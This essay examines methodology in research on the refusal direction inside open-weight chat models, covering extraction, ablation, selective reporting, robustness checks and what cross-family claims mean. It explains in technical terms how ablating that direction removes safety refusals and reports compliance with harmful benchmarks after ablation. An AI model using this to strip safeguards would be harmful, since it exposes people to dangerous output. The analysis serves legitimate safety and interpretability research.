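# Selective reporting and robustness checks in studies of how language models refuse

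## What a study of refusal inside language models measures

A chat model is a large language model trained further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Part of that extra training, called safety training, teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The model will then parse a sentence when asked but turn down a request for malware, typically with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Researchers call this behaviour refusal.

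Some developers publish the weights of their chat models, the billions of numbers set during training that determine what the model computes. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware, and read or alter any intermediate value in its computation. When a company offers a model only through its own interface, outsiders can see just its replies, so outside researchers who want to know how refusal works internally study open-weight models.

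Studies of refusal inside language models belong to mechanistic interpretability, which examines how a network's internal computations relate to its behaviour. The field's best-known result on refusal is that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses, and researchers have claimed this for many models at once. The reliability of such a claim depends on which models they tried and which they left out, how they chose the settings for each, how they counted refusals, and whether they repeated any runs.

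### Layers, activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It computes this prediction through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations change with every prompt, while the model's weights stay the same.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe how the layers pass information along. Each layer has an attention module, which mostly moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token. Both read from a shared channel, the residual stream, and add their output back into it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

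$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its part. Because every component adds to the stream, later layers can still read what an early layer wrote there.

The list of numbers for one token is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction is an arrow, or vector, in that space. Many interpretability researchers work on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions, so that the further an activation extends along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A refusal direction is a vector in a model's activation space that reduces refusals when removed and causes them when added. This definition describes only the effects of removing or adding the vector and leaves open what the vector represents.

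### The standard experiment

Most later work on refusal directions starts from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions, which they sampled from three public collections, and on 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday requests. A chat model wraps each request in a fixed template, so a few template tokens always follow the user's words. The researchers recorded the residual stream at those tokens, the last ones the model processes before it starts its reply. For each layer $l$ and each template position $i$, they subtracted one average from the other:

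$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmful}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmless}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation on prompt $t$. This is the difference-in-means method. Averaging removes the influence of any single prompt's subject and leaves whatever differs between the two groups. Those differences include refusal, the harmfulness of the requests, and any habit of phrasing that the harmful collections share and Alpaca lacks. The formula does not include whether the model refused. The researchers computed a candidate vector for every layer and position, tested the candidates on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, and kept one vector per model.

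What ties the vector to refusal is the next step, in which they intervened on the running model. Directional ablation removes the component of an activation that lies along the chosen direction. With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ for the vector scaled to length one,

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}.$$

As a two-dimensional example, let $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $\mathbf{x} = (5,\ 10)$. The product $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ is $3 + 8 = 11$, so the activation extends 11 units along the direction. Subtracting $11 \times (0.6,\ 0.8)$ removes this component and leaves $(-1.6,\ 1.2)$, the part of the activation at right angles to the direction. Arditi and colleagues removed the component at every layer and every token so that no later layer could add it back.

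The opposite intervention adds the vector to the activations: $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}$. They added it at its full length to every token, but only at the layer it came from. This shifts a harmless request's activations by exactly the distance between the two groups' averages.

The test used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark covering ten categories from fraud to physical harm, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. None of these overlapped with the earlier prompts. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained one of a dozen stock phrases, and a separate classifier judged whether it was unsafe. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and typically answered the harmless ones. Ablating the direction lowered refusal rates and led to unsafe replies. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests too.

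Arditi and colleagues report this result for 13 chat models from five model families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. (A model family is a set of models from one developer that share an architecture and training lineage, usually in several sizes.) They found a different vector for each model, and each vector worked in its own model.

### Why remove and add

They describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal, and the two interventions bear on the two halves of that description.

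Removing a component tests whether it is necessary for refusal. The test uses a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. If the model still refuses without the component, the component was not necessary. If it stops refusing, the component was necessary, at least for that request. Adding a vector tests whether it is sufficient to cause a refusal, which it is if the model then refuses a harmless request that it would normally answer.

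A vector can pass either the deletion test or the addition test and fail the other. If a model needs some component to write coherent sentences at all, deleting it would end refusals along with all other coherent output, but adding more of it to a harmless request would not cause a refusal. If a model has several separate triggers for refusal, adding any of them would cause a refusal, but deleting any one would change little because the others would still work. A study that reports only one of the two interventions has therefore shown less than it may appear to.

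Logical terms such as "necessary" are also stricter than the evidence, because the experiment yields a rate over 100 prompts and can show necessity only by degree. The natural measure is the residual refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model still refuses after the intervention. A reader who sees only the word "necessary" cannot tell whether that rate was 2% or 30%, since both count as a reduction.

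A direction that passes both tests may not fully explain refusal. Barez and colleagues use this case as an example, arguing that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only structure in the model that does so, or a complete account of how the model represents refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name.

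Work since 2024 mostly supports this caution. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two replies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each mediate refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for the harmfulness of a request from a direction for refusing it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that each has a distinct direction and that several components of refusal remain under ablation. But steering with any of those directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

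The single direction is better supported as a summary. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) examines three newer models and finds that the single best direction captures most of the set of directions for refusing harmful requests, between 73.5% and 79.7%.

### An existence proof

The 13 models date from 2023 and 2024, so the original result cannot by itself show how a 2026 model refuses. The method is still in use. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same two formulas to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but averages over prompts the model refused and prompts it did not.

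Arditi and colleagues call their paper "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how best to find the refusal direction, and they warn that the findings may not generalise to models they did not test.

Existence claims and general claims require different reporting. To show that a working direction exists in one model, a researcher can search as long and as freely as she likes. One success that holds up on fresh prompts is enough, however many candidates failed before it. A cross-model claim is that a finding about internal mechanisms holds in more than one model or family. For this kind of claim, failures are also evidence, so readers need to know how many models the researchers tried as well as how many they describe.

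### Selective reporting

Selective reporting means choosing which models, settings, measures or runs to report based on their results. Suppose a team tries a procedure on ten models and finds a working direction in five. If the paper covers only those five, every sentence in it can be true, but readers will think the procedure worked on every model the team tried.

The same thing can happen within a single model when a researcher tries many settings. Suppose a useless intervention has a 5% chance of looking successful on any one try. Across 20 independent tries, the chance of at least one apparent success is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, similarly prove that a machine learning researcher with enough configurations to choose from can report an improvement where none exists. *The More You Automate, the Less You See*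 (2025), a study of automated research systems, gives a simpler example of running many methods on the test set and then reporting the one that did well.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* also measures how well a single direction summarises over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. In all three models, it does this less well than it summarises refusal of harmful requests, but the gap is 32.8 percentage points on the LLaMA model and only 4.3 and 6.2 points on the other two. If the paper had reported only LLaMA, readers might have assumed the wide gap was typical. Instead, it reports all three figures and treats the over-refusal finding as established on LLaMA and weaker elsewhere, which is about as much as the figures support.

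None of this requires dishonesty. The National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) reports that US federal policy defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Falsification includes "omitting data or results such that the research is not accurately represented", so the worst selective reporting could count as misconduct. Honest error and differences of opinion do not. Under the 2024 rule of the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2025), an investigation that finds misconduct must also state whether the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The National Academies place a middle category of "detrimental" practices between fraud and good practice. Their news release, *New Report Calls for Action to Protect Integrity in Research* (2017), gives the example of misleading use of statistics that falls short of falsification. Most selective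 reporting probably belongs in this category. Readers can seldom infer a motive from a paper, and the motive doesn't change the numbers.

Researchers have to search through candidates to find a refusal direction, and some of what they try will fail. This exploratory search does no harm if they disclose it and run the final test on data they didn't use in the search. Arditi and colleagues meet both conditions in their choice of direction, since they describe the rule they used to pick among candidates and test the chosen direction on separate prompts.

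Teams also leave out models they lacked the resources to run. Barez and colleagues list compute, researcher time and slow iteration among the ordinary demands of mechanistic work, and a small group may have no machine that can hold a 70-billion-parameter model. Leaving out such a model narrows the claim without biasing it, because the team made the decision before seeing any result. For any missing model, one can ask whether it would have been in the paper had the result gone the other way. A model the team lacked the hardware to run would still be missing. But if the team ran a model and it went on refusing, the paper would very likely have included it if it had stopped, so leaving it out is selective reporting.

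### Robustness checks

A reader can learn from disclosure what the researchers tried, but not whether their conclusion depends on a choice they never varied. Testing that requires a robustness check, in which researchers change a defensible choice and repeat the analysis to see whether the conclusion still holds.

The term "robustness check" comes from older sciences, where its meaning is slightly narrower. Nosek, Hardwicke and colleagues (2022), in *Replicability, Robustness, and Reproducibility in Psychological Science*, distinguish three kinds of repetition. Reproducing a finding means running the same analysis on the same data, testing its robustness means running a different analysis on the same data, and replicating it means collecting different data. With language models the last two overlap, since a researcher can produce new data in an afternoon by changing the prompts. Using a new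 phrase list to spot refusals is a robustness check in the strict sense, and using a new set of harmful requests is closer to a replication, but both test whether the result depends on one arbitrary choice.

The largest measurement of how much such choices matter comes from outside AI. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and gave the original data to at least five independent analysts per claim. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Only 34 of the 100 claims were confirmed by every analyst who tested them. The researchers call the study exploratory, and its percentages should not be applied to refusal research, which uses different kinds of experiments and,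 as far as the published record shows, has had no comparable exercise on this scale.

The way to interpret a failed robustness check carries over to studies of refusal. Nosek and colleagues call a finding fragile when its support depends on particular analytic decisions, and they note that a fragile finding is not necessarily wrong. If a refusal direction works at one layer but not at the next, the direction at the first layer may still be real, but the claim about how easily such a direction can be found, and in how many models, needs to change.

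## What it means for a refusal finding to hold across model families

Researchers who call a refusal finding "universal" may mean that it holds across requests, languages or models. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* uses the word for a direction that works for every kind of harmful request to a single model. It cites Wang and colleagues, who in 2025 called the refusal direction universal across languages. Neither use refers to similarity between models.

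A claim that a refusal finding holds across model families can't mean that the same vector controls refusal in every model. Two models often have activations of different lengths, which makes it impossible to add a vector from one to the activations of the other. Even when the lengths match, there is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same coordinates. Anyone making a cross-model claim therefore has to specify what else the models share, and there are at least five candidates.

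### Five claims under one word

Let $C$ be the set of models a claim covers. Let $W(M, v)$ mean that vector $v$ works as a refusal direction in model $M$: removing $v$ and adding $v$ each change the refusal rate by at least some stated amount.

| Claim | With its quantifiers | Evidence that would support it | A single result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | For every $M$ in $C$ there is a $v$, possibly different each time, such that $W(M, v)$ | A working vector for each model, tested on fresh prompts | A model in which no vector works |
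| Procedure | There is a procedure $P$, fixed in advance, such that for every $M$ in $C$, $W(M, P(M))$ | Success in every model, with nothing adjusted by hand for any of them | A model in which the vector that $P$ returns fails |
| Layout | There is a relative depth $d$ (or a pattern of angles between directions) such that every $M$ in $C$ has a working $v$ near $d$ (or shows that pattern) | A search at every depth in every model, with overlapping results | A model with no working vector near $d$, or with clearly different angles |
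| Transfer | There is a way of translating vectors, built without refusal data from the target, such that for every pair $M, N$ in $C$ a vector that works in $M$ also works, once translated, in $N$ | Success for many pairs in both directions, and no effect from translated vectors that have nothing to do with refusal | A pair for which the translated vector fails |
| Size | There is a number $s$ such that for every $M$ in $C$ the effect is close to $s$ | The same measurement under the same conditions in every model, with a margin set beforehand | A model whose effect falls outside the margin |

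Saying that a refusal finding holds across model families can mean that a suitable vector exists for every model, or that a single procedure finds one in every model. The procedure may include an automatic search, as long as the search rule stays the same.

Each of the other four claims implies existence, though size does so only if the common effect is large enough to count. Existence implies none of them. The five claims also can't be arranged in a single order where each implies the one before it. For example, a fixed procedure could succeed in every model but find its vector at a different depth each time, and translated vectors could work in every model but have a much larger effect in some than in others.

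An existence claim is also the hardest of the five to refute, because an activation space has thousands of dimensions and a failed search shows only that this particular search failed. The same failure refutes a procedure claim, so a team that leaves out a model on which its procedure failed has hidden that refutation, even though its existence claim could still be true.

### What thirteen models support

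Arditi and colleagues make the existence claim. Their abstract says "for each model, we find a single direction", which correctly allows the direction to differ between models. They also come fairly close to the procedure claim, because they ranked the candidate vectors for all 13 models by the same rule. But that rule depends on the words that typically open a refusal, and the researchers supplied those separately for each family.

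Their own results are evidence against the layout claim. The vector they selected for Llama-2 70B comes from 26% of the way through the layers, and the one for Qwen 72B from 78%. Size and family don't explain the variation in any simple way, since the vectors for the three Llama-2 models come from 44%, 65% and 26% of the way through, in order of increasing model size. These results don't refute the claim, because the selection rule keeps only the best-scoring candidate, and another at a very different depth may score nearly as well. Settling the question would require the scores of every candidate in every model, but the paper plots them only for Llama-3 8B.

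The claim about the size of the effect holds up less well, or at least it must also specify whether the models had a system prompt. The researchers tested permanently edited versions of six models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a second public benchmark, and used a classifier to judge how often each model complied. They ran the test with and without each model's default system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. With the prompt, the edited Qwen 72B complied with 78.0% of the requests and the edited Llama-2 70B with 4.4%. Without it, the figures were 79.2% and 62.9%. The two models' compliance rates were therefore roughly similar without the system prompt, but differed by a factor of almost 18 with it.

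Llama-2 and Qwen seem to differ in how strongly they respond to system prompts in general. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's does not, but when Arditi and colleagues gave the Llama-2 prompt to the Qwen models, their compliance hardly changed. They then tried 12 varied system prompts on the two 7B models. Llama-2 complied with 30.0% of requests on average, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points across the prompts, and Qwen with 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9. Anyone who claims that an effect is of similar size everywhere has to specify the conditions, because they can determine whether the claim is true.

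### An ordering that replicates and a degree that does not

The fullest replication of a geometric finding about refusal is in the appendix to *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. The main experiments use only Llama-3.1-8B. In the appendix, the researchers repeated the geometric part on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B with a larger set of 3,725 prompts. These prompts place the same kinds of content in twelve different tasks, such as translating a sentence or listing its keywords.

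They first measured how well the activations cluster, using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to +1 and is higher when clusters are tight and well separated. Grouped by task, the activations reached a peak score of 0.454 on LLaMA, 0.551 on Qwen and 0.445 on Gemma. Grouped within each task by whether the model refused, the activations scored far lower in all three models, and the peak came at a later layer. This part of the finding replicates well, since the activations separated much more clearly by task than by over-refusal in every model tested.

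The other measurement concerns how much of a set of refusal directions, one per task, a single best direction can capture.

| Model | Harmful requests | Over-refusal | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% | 4.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 |

The ordering is the same for all three models, but three is a small sample. If each of the other two models were equally likely to show either ordering, both would match LLaMA by chance one time in four. The study also reports only single runs, so it cannot show whether a gap of 4.3 points is distinguishable from zero.

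Almost all the disagreement between the models is in the over-refusal column, where the figures span 27.7 points, compared with 6.2 for harmful requests. But a single direction summarises over-refusal on Qwen slightly better than it summarises refusal of harmful requests on Gemma, which counts against any general statement that over-refusal is the more scattered of the two.

The angle between the average direction for over-refusal and the direction for refusing harmful requests also varies between models. In the appendix, their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles, is 0.67 on LLaMA and 0.90 on Gemma. These values correspond to angles of about 48 and 26 degrees, so the two directions are close to being the same on Gemma.

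The main text gives a different figure for the same LLaMA model, 0.41 (about 66 degrees), measured at one layer with a smaller set of prompts covering five tasks. Changing the prompts, and perhaps the layer, therefore moved the figure by 0.26 within one model, more than the 0.23 difference between LLaMA and Gemma. The cross-model comparison used the same prompts throughout, so it is fair for those prompts. But the figure varies too much with the choice of prompts to be treated yet as a property of a model family.

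The researchers sensibly call only the half of their result about harmful requests "close to model-invariant". Their abstract and conclusion are less careful and state the contrast between the two kinds of refusal without naming a model. Their tests of removing a direction are also on LLaMA, so the replication shows where the directions lie in the other two models but not what they do there.

### Eight pairs of models

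A refusal direction might sit at different depths in two models and still be, in some sense, the same direction. The most direct attempt to show this is Cristofano's *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, a single-author preprint from January 2026. Cristofano extracts a refusal direction from a donor model, translates it for a target model, and checks whether the target then refuses less.

The claim is narrower than the paper's title. Cristofano calls it operational and limits it to the model families and training methods tested. It does not imply that future models will share the same geometry or that refusal will always reduce to a few directions.

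The tests cover eight of the 30 possible ordered pairs of six models, which come from four families. Two pairs are within a family, and every donor is a Qwen or a Ministral model. Before the intervention, the targets refused between 92% and 99% of harmful prompts. Afterwards, they refused 0% in both pairs within a family and between 1% and 14% in the six pairs across families.

Any crude disturbance of a model might stop it refusing, so the controls matter as much as the results. On the pair with the 14% residual, from Qwen3-VL-8B to Ministral-3-3B, the translated direction lowered refusals by 81 percentage points. A random vector of equal length lowered them by 2.1 points, and the right direction applied at shuffled layers lowered them by 5.6. A direction for an unrelated concept, mathematics, translated in the same way, raised them by 1.2. These controls rule out crude disturbance for this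 pair. For three other pairs, Cristofano reports the random-vector control each time, the shuffled-layer control once, and the unrelated-concept control not at all. Cristofano reports no controls for the remaining four pairs.

A more serious problem is that the translation may break the condition that it use no refusal data from the target. It runs through 20 concepts that Cristofano measures in both models, supposedly with only benign prompts on the target's side. Yet the appendix's list of concepts includes one that contrasts harmful requests with benign ones, and another that contrasts compliant answers with refusals. Researchers compute refusal directions from nearly the same contrasts. The target may thus have supplied much of its own refusal direction, in which case the experiment is better evidence that the direction exists in the target than that it transfers from the donor. A control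 that used the target's own harm and refusal concepts, with no donor, would separate the two explanations, but Cristofano doesn't report one.

Two smaller discrepancies make the result hard to check. The paper describes its "GPT-OSS-20B" as an anonymised internal research model, but its reference list cites OpenAI's public model of that name. It also reports 300 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, but Arditi and colleagues describe JailbreakBench as a set of 100, and the paper does not explain the difference.

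*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites Kissane and colleagues, who found in 2024 that refusal directions from chat models also work in base models, the versions before chat training. This transfer is easier than transfer between families because a chat model inherits its coordinates from its base model, so the direction needs no translation. The finding therefore does not extend to separate families.

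### From tested models to untested ones

If $C$ contains only the models in a paper, a researcher can establish any of the five claims by checking them all. But people usually want to know about untested models, so the tested ones serve as a sample. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what would justify generalizing from that sample. Trott treats a model as a combination of an architecture, a set of starting weights and a body of training data, and a difference in any of these could change its mechanisms. Interpretability researchers seldom say which population of models they mean or why their sample represents it. The available models are not a representative sample anyway, because developers release models for their own reasons.

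Trott proposes five ways in which a mechanism in one model may correspond to a mechanism in another, and shows in a case study that two models can match in one way and differ in another. Trott studied a simple component, an attention head that attends mainly to the token (a word or piece of a word) just before the current one. The study used the Pythia models, a suite built for research, at four sizes with nine random seeds (different starting weights) each. These heads appeared at about the same point in training in every model, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but the layer they appeared in varied, even between seeds of the same model size. Trott measured only where the heads direct their attention and did not test whether the models' predictions depend on them.

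Applied to refusal, the five respects give an uneven picture:

- **Function.** The components do the same job in both models. Trott treats this as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same, and the existence claim meets it for the 13 models of Arditi and colleagues.
- **Position.** The components sit at the same depth, absolute or relative. The selected directions range from about a quarter to over three quarters of the way through, so there is little sign of this.
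- **Development.** The components appear at the same stage of training. None of the refusal studies discussed here follows a direction through training, and few developers publish the intermediate versions that this would take.
- **Relations.** The components connect to other components in the same way. Arditi and colleagues traced which attention heads write to the direction, but in one model, Qwen 1.8B. The over-refusal researchers swapped the outputs of single heads in LLaMA, and the strongest of them reversed 3 of 49 over-refusals. Nobody can compare the two models from these results.
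- **Configuration.** The components have the same geometry. Here there is the ordering that replicates in three models, and a correlation of 0.865 that Cristofano reports between the concept profiles of refusal in one Qwen and one Ministral model.

Trott also reasons that if findings generalise at all, they should do so first between models that differ as little as possible, such as two seeds of one architecture. Researchers on refusal have mostly compared families that differ in architecture, data and safety training all at once. When over-refusal results differ between LLaMA and Gemma, the cause could be any of these or an accident of one training run, since two copies of LLaMA trained from different seeds might differ just as much. Trott points to Pythia and OLMo 2 as models open enough for controlled comparisons. A team could give several copies of such a model the same safety training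 and measure how far their refusal directions vary, which would provide the baseline now missing for judging differences between families.

The framework describes how mechanisms correspond, so it does not cover how much adjustment a researcher needed to find them or how large their effects are, both of which matter for refusal. A finding could do well in all five respects and still fail as a procedure claim or a size claim.

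### Whether two studies measure the same refusal

Comparing refusal findings across model families assumes that the studies measure the same behaviour. Chat models decline harmful requests, but they also decline requests that are incomplete, call for something they cannot do, or treat them as a person. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* derives a separate direction from each of 11 such categories, and its results give some idea of how much the choice of category matters.

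On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between the directions for different categories ranges from −0.06, for incomplete requests and over-refusal, to 0.92, for hate speech and assistance with crime. Noise can't account for this spread, because when the researchers drew fresh samples of prompts from the same category and recomputed the direction, the average similarity was above 0.95 in every case. Even among the six safety categories, similarity ranges from 0.51 to 0.92. Two teams could therefore study the same model, both describe their work as being about harmful requests, and find directions about 60 degrees apart because they took their prompts from different collections. If they had studied different models, they might well have attributed the difference to the models.

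The removal experiments raise the same concern. When researchers removed the direction derived from XSTest, a set of prompts for testing over-refusal, Qwen-7B stopped refusing 73.5% of the requests it had previously refused, compared with 32.9% for Llama-3-8B and 4.0% for Gemma. Removing a direction derived from a mixture of all 11 categories raised these figures to 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. A team using only XSTest prompts would have reported success on Qwen and failure on Gemma. But the mixture result shows that Gemma has a working direction, so the existence claim holds for Gemma even though the procedure claim fails.

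These percentages need some caution because the researchers chose where to read the direction separately for each model, and part of the difference may come from that choice. The paper also says that removing a safety direction made safety refusals collapse on a smaller test set. That is hard to reconcile with the larger test, where the direction from the core safety category changed only 12.5%, 14.1% and 1.8% of refusals.

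Adding a direction with the same label can also produce different behaviour in different models. The researchers added the direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person, then had a language model sort the resulting refusals, 25 for each model. All 25 of Gemma's refusals were statements that the model lacked some ability, while the most common kind on Llama and Qwen was a safety refusal, at 48% and 64%. Results were more consistent for the six directions derived from safety-related requests. Refusals that cited safety or ethics were the most common kind every time, though their share ranged from 56% to 100%. Cross-model claims are therefore best supported when they concern plainly harmful requests and every model is given the same ones. The researchers describe their findings as applying to models like the three they tested, which are chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters,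 and state that they do not claim the findings are universal.

### Whether the existence claim is enough for safety

A critic could accept all these distinctions and still argue that the weakest claim is enough to establish a safety problem. If every open-weight model contains some direction whose removal ends its refusals, then anyone with the weights can end them, regardless of the direction's depth or whether it resembles the one in another model. Arditi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, writing that their findings "underscore the brittleness of current safety fine-tuning methods".

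The critic is largely right about the models the researchers tested. Llama-2's low compliance under its default system prompt is not very reassuring either because, as the researchers point out, someone who controls the model can leave the prompt out.

Most conclusions about safety go further than that, however. A policy on open-weight releases concerns next year's models, and inferring that they will have a refusal direction because 13 older models do is the kind of inference that Trott finds poorly supported. A statement that refusals are *easy* to remove depends on the procedure claim, since a direction that takes an expert weeks to find in each new model poses a different risk from one that a fixed script finds every time. Defensive uses require even more. A developer who monitors refusal directions for signs of tampering can reuse one model's monitor in another only if something like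 the layout or transfer claim holds.

The critic might answer that researchers can simply repeat the search on each new model instead of generalising. Trott considers this reply for interpretability as a whole and argues that a theory would still help make sense of the similarities and differences between models. The reply is stronger for refusal, because the search takes little compute. But repeating the search on many models tests the procedure claim, and the results are informative only if researchers report the failures as well as the successes.

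Finding one direction whose removal stops a model from refusing also leaves open whether other directions would work, although the phrase "a single direction" may suggest that there is only one. Someone who wants to remove refusals needs only one that works, but a developer who hardens a model against the loss of that direction has to know whether removing another would work just as well.

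## Which models are counted and which are left out

Arditi and colleagues chose 13 safety-trained models, which they call a diverse set, to see how general their findings were.

| Family | Developer | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Chat | Alibaba | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | Fine-tuning |
| Yi Chat | 01.AI | 6, 34 | Fine-tuning |
| Gemma IT | Google | 2, 7 | Preference optimisation |
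| Llama-2 Chat | Meta | 7, 13, 70 | Preference optimisation |
| Llama-3 Instruct | Meta | 8, 70 | Preference optimisation |

In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model to imitate example replies. In preference optimisation, the developer also uses comparisons between better and worse replies.

The list covers a wide range of sizes and both kinds of training, but it is less varied than readers might expect from 13 models. Four are Qwen models. Meta made two of the five families, so the list covers only four developers. Qwen and Yi also share a chat template.

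### What thirteen successes can rule out

A run of successes can't show that a method never fails, but it does limit how often the method plausibly fails. Suppose the method fails on a share $f$ of all chat models, and a researcher draws $n$ models at random. The chance that all $n$ succeed is $(1-f)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

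When a method succeeds on all 13 models tested, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 21%, so the result is compatible with a method that fails on one model in five. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 successes with no failures.

The formula treats every model as an independent draw, but models in one family are closely related, so a success on one makes a success on another more likely. On HarmBench with default system prompts, for example, Arditi and colleagues' three edited Llama-2 models complied with 22.6%, 6.9% and 4.4% of harmful requests, while their three edited Qwen models complied with 79.2%, 84.3% and 78.0%. If the models in a family always succeeded or failed together, the 13 results would count as only five independent ones, and five successes in five are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 45%. Counting developers instead of families raises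 that limit to 53%. The right limit probably lies between 21% and 45%, but the 13 results can't narrow it down because they include no failures from which to estimate how strongly failures cluster within families.

Both bounds also assume random sampling, but the researchers picked popular models with public weights, and no complete list of chat models exists to draw from. If popular models resemble one another more than they resemble the rest, the failure rate among the rest could exceed either bound. The bounds also assume that every tested model was reported. If one failed model was left out, the result would be 13 out of 14, and the 21% bound would rise to about 30%.

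Counting may be too crude, because there are reasons to expect untested models to behave like tested ones. In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from each of four chat models and measured how closely activations in the corresponding base model aligned with it. The alignment was high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones. They suggest that safety training reuses a direction the model had already learned from its general training text. If so, most models trained on similar text probably have such a direction, and the true failure rate is likely to be well below 45%. However, the measurement shows only that the direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in base models. It is still a guess that safety training then makes refusal depend on that direction in an untested model.

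### Six models that are closer to three

Researchers can also raise a count by including altered copies of the same model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, report results "across all six models". They compare refusals of questions whose answers the model cannot know, such as a fictional character's phone number, with refusals of unsafe requests, such as a request for a private person's number. For each kind of refusal, they compute a direction from the difference between prompts that the models refuse and closely matched prompts that the models answer.

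The six models are Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and a copy of each that the researchers trained further to refuse in both situations. Developers often don't disclose how they trained a model to refuse. Giving all three models the same extra training is a useful robustness check because it shows whether the result depends on differences in the developers' training. However, each copy starts from its original's weights and mostly gives figures similar to the original's.

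| Model | Similarity of activations, original | Same, copy | Similarity of directions, original | Same, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.898 | 0.898 | 0.794 | 0.745 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.983 | 0.980 | 0.789 | 0.750 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.711 | 0.699 |

The first pair of columns compares the model's activations on the two kinds of refused prompt, and the second pair compares the two refusal directions at the layer where they are most similar. On the first measure, each copy is within 0.009 of its original, while the three originals differ from one another by up to 0.085. On the second measure, copies differ from their originals by up to 0.049, so the extra training did have some effect.

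Counting six models instead of three matters most for the study's main finding, that classifiers transfer better in one direction than the other. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy. The researchers had expected this ordering, and it appeared in every model. If each ordering were equally likely, six independent models would all match the prediction by chance one time in 64, and three would do so one time in eight.

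Son and colleagues later repeated the main measurements on Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B and found the same pattern. Both models come from developers already in the sample, so the results are better evidence that the finding holds for new releases than that it holds for new developers.

The choice of models also affected which prompts were used. The researchers built 269 sets of four matched prompts and kept the 213 sets in which all six models refused the two prompts meant to be refused and answered the other two. This filter makes sense for studying activations during refusal, but it removes prompts on which the models disagree, which may partly explain why the remaining results are similar. The two later models were not used in the filtering, so each is more informative than one of the original six.

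### Models that refuse too little to test

Arditi and colleagues used Mistral 7B Instruct to write the examples of compliant replies they needed to compare ablation with ordinary further training, but they did not use it as a test case. They described it as a "competent chat model with low refusal rates".

Leaving out a model that seldom refuses is reasonable, because the removal test can only show an effect if there are refusals to remove. If a model refuses only 5 of 100 harmful requests, even a perfect intervention can lower the count by just 5, which is hard to tell from noise. Arditi and colleagues describe applying a similar condition to prompts by filtering out harmful instructions that they estimate the model has less than a 50% chance of refusing. Neither condition is selective reporting, as long as researchers apply it before they see what the intervention does.

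Including only models that reliably refuse narrows the claim from chat models in general to those models. The condition is also needed for only half of the standard experiment. The other half adds a vector to see whether a model starts to refuse, which requires no refusals beforehand, so researchers could run it on a model like Mistral. If the model then began to refuse, it would have a mechanism for refusal that harmful requests seldom activate.

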